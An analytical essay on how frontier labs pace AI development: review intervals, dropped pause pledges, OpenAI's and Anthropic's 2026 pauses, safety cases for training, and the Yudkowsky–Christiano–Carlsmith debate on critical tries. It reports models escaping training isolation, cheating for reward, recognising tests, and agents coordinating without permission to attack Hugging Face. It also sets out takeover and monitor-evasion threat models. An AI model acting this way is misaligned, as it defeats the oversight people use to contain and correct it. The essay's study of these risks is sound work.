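A fixed waiting period becomes less effective if companies make more progress in the same time. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. At exactly twice the pace, a company that reviews its safety every three months would make as much progress between reviews as it once made in six months.

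The company can keep both its step size and its waiting time only by slowing down. Holding reviews twice as often would keep the steps the same size, but stolen data or a hidden flaw wouldn't come to light any sooner, so each review would have less evidence about the previous step.

Such an estimate depends on how fast the models would have improved without AI, which nobody can observe directly, and one company's speed-up is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. METR does have some independence and inside access, since Anthropic agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices. The argument for adjusting waiting periods to the pace of progress doesn't require a precise figure. If progress were only 50% faster, a three-month interval would still contain four and a half months of progress at the old pace.

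### Pledges to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in an early comparison that companies' first policies included commitments to halt development or deployment if their protections were inadequate for the risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a commitment, but in February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

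This change makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which may also be when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't say what evidence would trigger this, whereas the rule in a drug trial ends dosing after one serious reaction. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise that nobody can build AI safely and then act on it.

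In practice, both companies have recently paused some work:

| Work paused | Pause began | Work restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
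| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | November | January 2027 at the earliest |

The August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the critical level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold, to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. These served as proxy experiments before the more dangerous stage. OpenAI had defined the critical level in advance, so pausing on evidence that Astra might reach it resembles a stopping rule. But the attack had already happened by then, and the September pause also followed an escape.

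Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the pause will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers that detect misuse. The pause protects the public from misuse of a finished model, but not from what that model might do inside the company.

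OpenAI also has a stopping rule for individual runs. Under the version it described in August, staff should pause the affected activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, a human began reviewing an alert three minutes after the system raised it, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. If the August rule covered that alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI later recommended automatic pauses, which would remove this delay.

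### What a safety case for training would have to show

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Engineers call such a document a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent, although safety-critical industries have used them for much longer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

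Their definition sets a demanding standard for a training run. "Acceptably safe" requires someone to state how much risk is acceptable before seeing whether the run meets that limit. The "given context" includes every tool and outside connection the model could reach. A "defensible" argument should survive criticism from people trying to find a flaw in it. Because the model keeps changing during training, the argument must also cover versions that don't exist when the developer writes it.

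OpenAI's guidelines group evidence under alignment, containment and monitoring. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines call for developers to stop rewarding models that cheat, have agents try to break out of the training environment, and keep unalterable records of what agents do. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set specific levels that would block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star".

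A list of completed checks wouldn't be enough, because the checks may share a weakness. Suppose separate tests find that a model gets out of its environment in 10% of runs and that monitoring misses 10% of escapes. A model would then escape unnoticed in 1% of runs, provided monitoring works equally well on models able to escape. But if those models are also better at hiding and monitoring misses half of their escapes, the figure rises to 5%. A developer who relies on both defences therefore needs to test them together against a model that can defeat one of them.

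The strongest attacker available for testing is usually a model the developer already has, but the training run may produce a stronger one. OpenAI suggests using intermediate versions from frontier training runs as attackers, after a safety analysis. This makes the test more realistic, but the developer gets the evidence only after part of the run has taken place, so a safety case written once at the start could not include it. It would be better to approve the run in parts, test each intermediate version before the next part begins, and limit how much the model may improve in between.

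Lifland doubts that safety cases are currently the right way to control the pace. He prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks contested judgement calls about blocking a model are unavoidable because risk assessment is poor. Inspectors could check a compute limit more easily than an argument about a model's intentions, but compliance would not show that a particular run was safe, because a company could stay within the limit and still train a dangerous model with a better algorithm.

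### Rivals, self-assessment and the cost of delay

A company that waits alone may let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Parekh reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead China by more than a year. If Lifland is right that many years are necessary, no company or country has a large enough lead to wait that long alone. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

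Amodei wants to use the time available without stopping. He argues that a law would hold competitors to the same waiting period, and that responsible practices at one company can pressure others to copy them. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators, which is some evidence for the second claim, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a long pause would be.

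Companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their conditions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes internal councils and advisory groups that review a company's response when a model reaches a risk threshold. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November pretraining date or can verify the new one. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. It also points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts, and what counts as research to make models more capable.

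Outside evaluators could check that line if they had enough access. Amodei proposes giving them roughly the access employees have, and letting a government authority block training or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable. thezvi supports both ideas but says companies have so far given less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without being honest about its risks.

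Delay has drawbacks, which depend on what the company stops doing. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Amodei also says delay harms patients, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic's six-week delay may have been less disruptive than it appears, because the company kept its current products on sale while it delayed a training run whose benefits and dangers both lay in the future. Tech Trenches notes that the company also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

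## The argument over whether incremental scaling keeps each step safe

OpenAI has defended gradual progress as a safety measure for years. Under what it calls *iterative deployment*, it releases weaker systems, learns how they fail and how people misuse them, and applies the lessons to stronger ones. Its aim in 2023, quoted in the blog essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, was to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In the plan itself, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI added that it would change course if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

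OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* put the case more strongly in 2025. The company had once expected the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. It was therefore extra cautious with early models and at first withheld GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its problems with an unreleased model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

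Two researchers quoted in the discussion of *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) give independent arguments for the same conclusion. Both work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. Paul Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about which methods work through experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

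The argument has three premises. Each model has to resemble the last one closely enough for experience with that one to be useful. Dangerous tendencies have to appear first in a mild form, while people can still correct them. The corrections then have to work on the next model too. OpenAI itself qualifies the last premise in its 2025 statement, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that the word "continuous" leaves the expected pace unclear, and that OpenAI should have to prove the assumptions its plan relies on.

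### When failure can no longer be corrected

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposing case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into an early period, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a later one, when it could do both and safety depends on it never trying. They argue that developers can test their methods only in the early period but need them to work in the later one.

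*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, illustrates the difficulty with an example. Suppose you want to make your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, also on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow. Slow progress gives researchers more time with weak AI, but they still have to make the move to AI that people can't stop.

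Yudkowsky's 2026 essay compares this to launching a space probe. Engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander so that they could fix problems from Earth by sending software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, under conditions that no test on Earth could fully reproduce. NASA understood the physics of its probes far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI model.

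These examples show that careful engineers can fail at something they can try only once, but not how often this happens. Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years when the update cut off contact with it.

Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before it. Yudkowsky denies holding the second view. Both sides accept that researchers can learn something from weaker models, but they still disagree about whether researchers can learn enough to get the first critical try right.

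An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is optimistic about incremental scaling and continues the story of Bob. In practice there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last, working as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as the mayor of a real town. To surprise everyone at the end, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks this is possible but highly unlikely, and expects to see failures "growing in magnitude" along the way. A critic replies that developers could correct every failure they see and still miss one that appears only when a takeover would succeed.

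*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI takeover is more than 98% likely, but still calls a takeover plausible. A Lawfare review of his book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

### Which try would be critical

Joe Carlsmith tries to clarify the dispute in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He counts any action as a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would be fatal if false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one because the water might be poisoned, but people don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely. The label therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous an action is.

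People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. The Moon landing succeeded because engineers had practised under similar but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a separate claim that such practice won't teach people enough.

Carlsmith defines the critical point as the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

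| Version | What would have to happen | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent takes over without help from other AI agents | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist any one agent |
| Coordination | Several agents take over together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power at about the same time without a common plan | Harder still, because preventing communication would not be enough |
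| Long-term correlation | The same, over a longer period | Easier than the short-term version, because people have more time to respond |

Small steps help most in the unilateral version. If each new model is only slightly more capable than competing models, the rest of the world has a better chance of containing it. The other versions depend on how many agents are in use and how much power they collectively hold. A society could reach one of those critical points by deploying more copies of a familiar model, without an unusually large step in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated without permission. Carlsmith recommends more research on preventing AI agents from coordinating.

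He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is happening. Passing one safely doesn't end the danger, since developers may then build a more powerful system and face another.

### Trial and error against precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised what he called "trial without error", a rule that forbids people to try something until they can show it will do no harm. Trying it is often the only way to show this. Wildavsky thought the rule would also prevent society from discovering things that make people safer. He preferred many small trials, whose mistakes society could survive and learn from.

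Iterative deployment resembles the approach Wildavsky defends, but his argument is strongest when a mistake stays small. It offers little guidance on a trial that could destroy the society meant to learn from it.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied how the United States regulated nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other risky technologies. They described a more cautious kind of trial and error, which starts with precautions against the worst plausible outcome. Researchers then test how real the danger is, and regulators relax or tighten the rules accordingly. One of their examples is genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, then resumed them under strict containment rules that required weakened bacteria for some of the work. Regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated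 that the risks were lower than people had feared.

This approach suits AI only if developers have a precaution that would still work if the model turned out to be as dangerous as people fear. Isolating models during training and testing is the obvious candidate, but models escaped isolation several times in 2026.

The two approaches also differ on the burden of proof. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's 2025 statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under Morone and Woodhouse's approach, precautions stay in place until evidence justifies relaxing them. OpenAI's later proposal for safety cases in training is closer to their approach.

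### How much a safe record proves

Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others. The total risk from twenty models is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

If five companies each build twenty models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. The risk of each step can look acceptable even when the total risk does not.

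A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that if the series of steps never ends, the risk per step has to keep falling quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves with each step, the total risk stays below 2%. If it falls as 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain, although the total risk is only about 7% after 1,000 steps. How quickly the risk must fall therefore depends on how many steps people intend to take.

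The risks of successive steps may also be correlated. Carlsmith imagines an experiment near a volcano that might, for all anyone knows, set off an eruption that kills everyone. The uncertainty could be about the volcano itself, in which case either every way of running the experiment is safe or every way is fatal. If twenty models share a 1% risk of this kind, the total risk is 1%, compared with 18% if the risks were independent, and it disappears once the first model proves safe. With AI, some risks may be shared in this way while others arise with each new model.

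A safe record is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. As with the pendulum tests, twenty safe steps are consistent with a risk of up to about 14% per step at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 safe steps, which would take 30 years for a company that trained ten frontier models a year.

Even that calculation assumes that every step has the same risk, but scaling is meant to make each model more capable than the last. Suppose one person predicts that all future models will be safe, and another predicts that the first twenty will be safe and the twenty-first will cause a disaster. Twenty safe models give no reason to prefer either prediction. Yudkowsky notes that reactors of the Chernobyl type ran for many years before one exploded. It exploded during a safety test, under conditions that differed from normal operation.

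The collider debate also raised the problem that nobody would survive to record a total catastrophe. If 1,000 civilisations each took twenty steps with a 1% risk of extinction per step, and another 1,000 did so with a 20% risk, about 818 of the first group and 12 of the second would survive, and every survivor would see a perfect record. On one view, survivors should conclude that they are probably in the safer group, because it has far more survivors. On another, the record is no evidence, because anyone able to examine it would have found it perfect. Smaller accidents don't raise this problem, since people survive to count them, but they are informative about the larger danger only if the two have similar causes.

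### Where the two sides disagree about the four conditions

Small steps can help if damage grows with the distance past a threshold, if a warning comes in time, if people can repair the damage from crossing the threshold, or if experience at one level makes the next one safer.

The optimistic researcher expects the first serious failures from overshoot to do limited damage, because models will probably acquire different dangerous abilities at different times and can do many bad things short of taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think going slightly too far could be enough to kill everyone. The AI in their book's fictional catastrophe is not far beyond human ability. The two sides disagree about whether there will be a period in which misaligned AI attempts something serious and fails. One participant in the discussion suggests there might be, because an AI that expects stronger systems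 to replace it might act even with only a 10% chance of success.

A takeover attempt by a model too weak to succeed would also be a warning. The optimistic researcher doubts that a misaligned model would wait quietly for later models to act, since it would have to care about takeover above all else and believe those models were on its side. The pessimists answer that a capable model would see that acting early was foolish. The chance of a warning depends heavily on whether models hide for the same reason. Suppose five misaligned models come before the first that could take over, and each has a 30% chance of giving itself away. If the chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one model does so. If either all five give themselves away or none does, the chance of a warning is 30%.

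Both sides accept that people might see a warning and fail to respond. The optimistic researcher concedes that developers could "explain away" failures. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a warning is useless to people who don't know what to do about it. Their example is Titan, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* until it imploded in 2023, killing all five people on board. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they say it is hard to predict whether AI will produce a major warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says it is quite plausible that no warning will bring an adequate response.

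The events of 2026 support part of each position, because OpenAI's models showed early signs of danger and OpenAI failed to act on several of them.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they don't know how to prevent it. It compares this to bowling with bumpers, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. The strategy is meant for early AGI systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with later ones that could resist being fixed. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, but they conflict over how capable a system can become before the bumpers stop working. As with Viking 1, if the means of correction fail, developers may have no other way to intervene.

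The most important condition for OpenAI is that protection improves between steps, and it hopes to use more capable AI to help align later models. In a 2025 statement, it said this was "not yet proven". The optimistic researcher doubts that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after another 16-hour training run. A critic answers that some methods work at a small scale and fail at a larger one. Another participant says a change of environment isn't always a problem, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

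Estimates differ widely on how much extra time would help. A commenter on *The Problem* thinks three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less from such a period, because researchers don't understand the inner workings of the models they study.

Developers can already gather some evidence on whether incremental scaling keeps each step safe. One critic in the discussion of the *Non-review* wants them to bring known failures, such as lying or deleting people's code, close to zero before they advance. Another warns that researchers may mistake a falling failure rate for real progress. A more direct test would be to apply a correction developed for one model, unchanged, to the next and measure how much of its effect remains. Repeating this over several generations would show how well corrections carry over between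 models weak enough to study safely, but developers would still have to guess whether they would work on the first model too capable to study safely.
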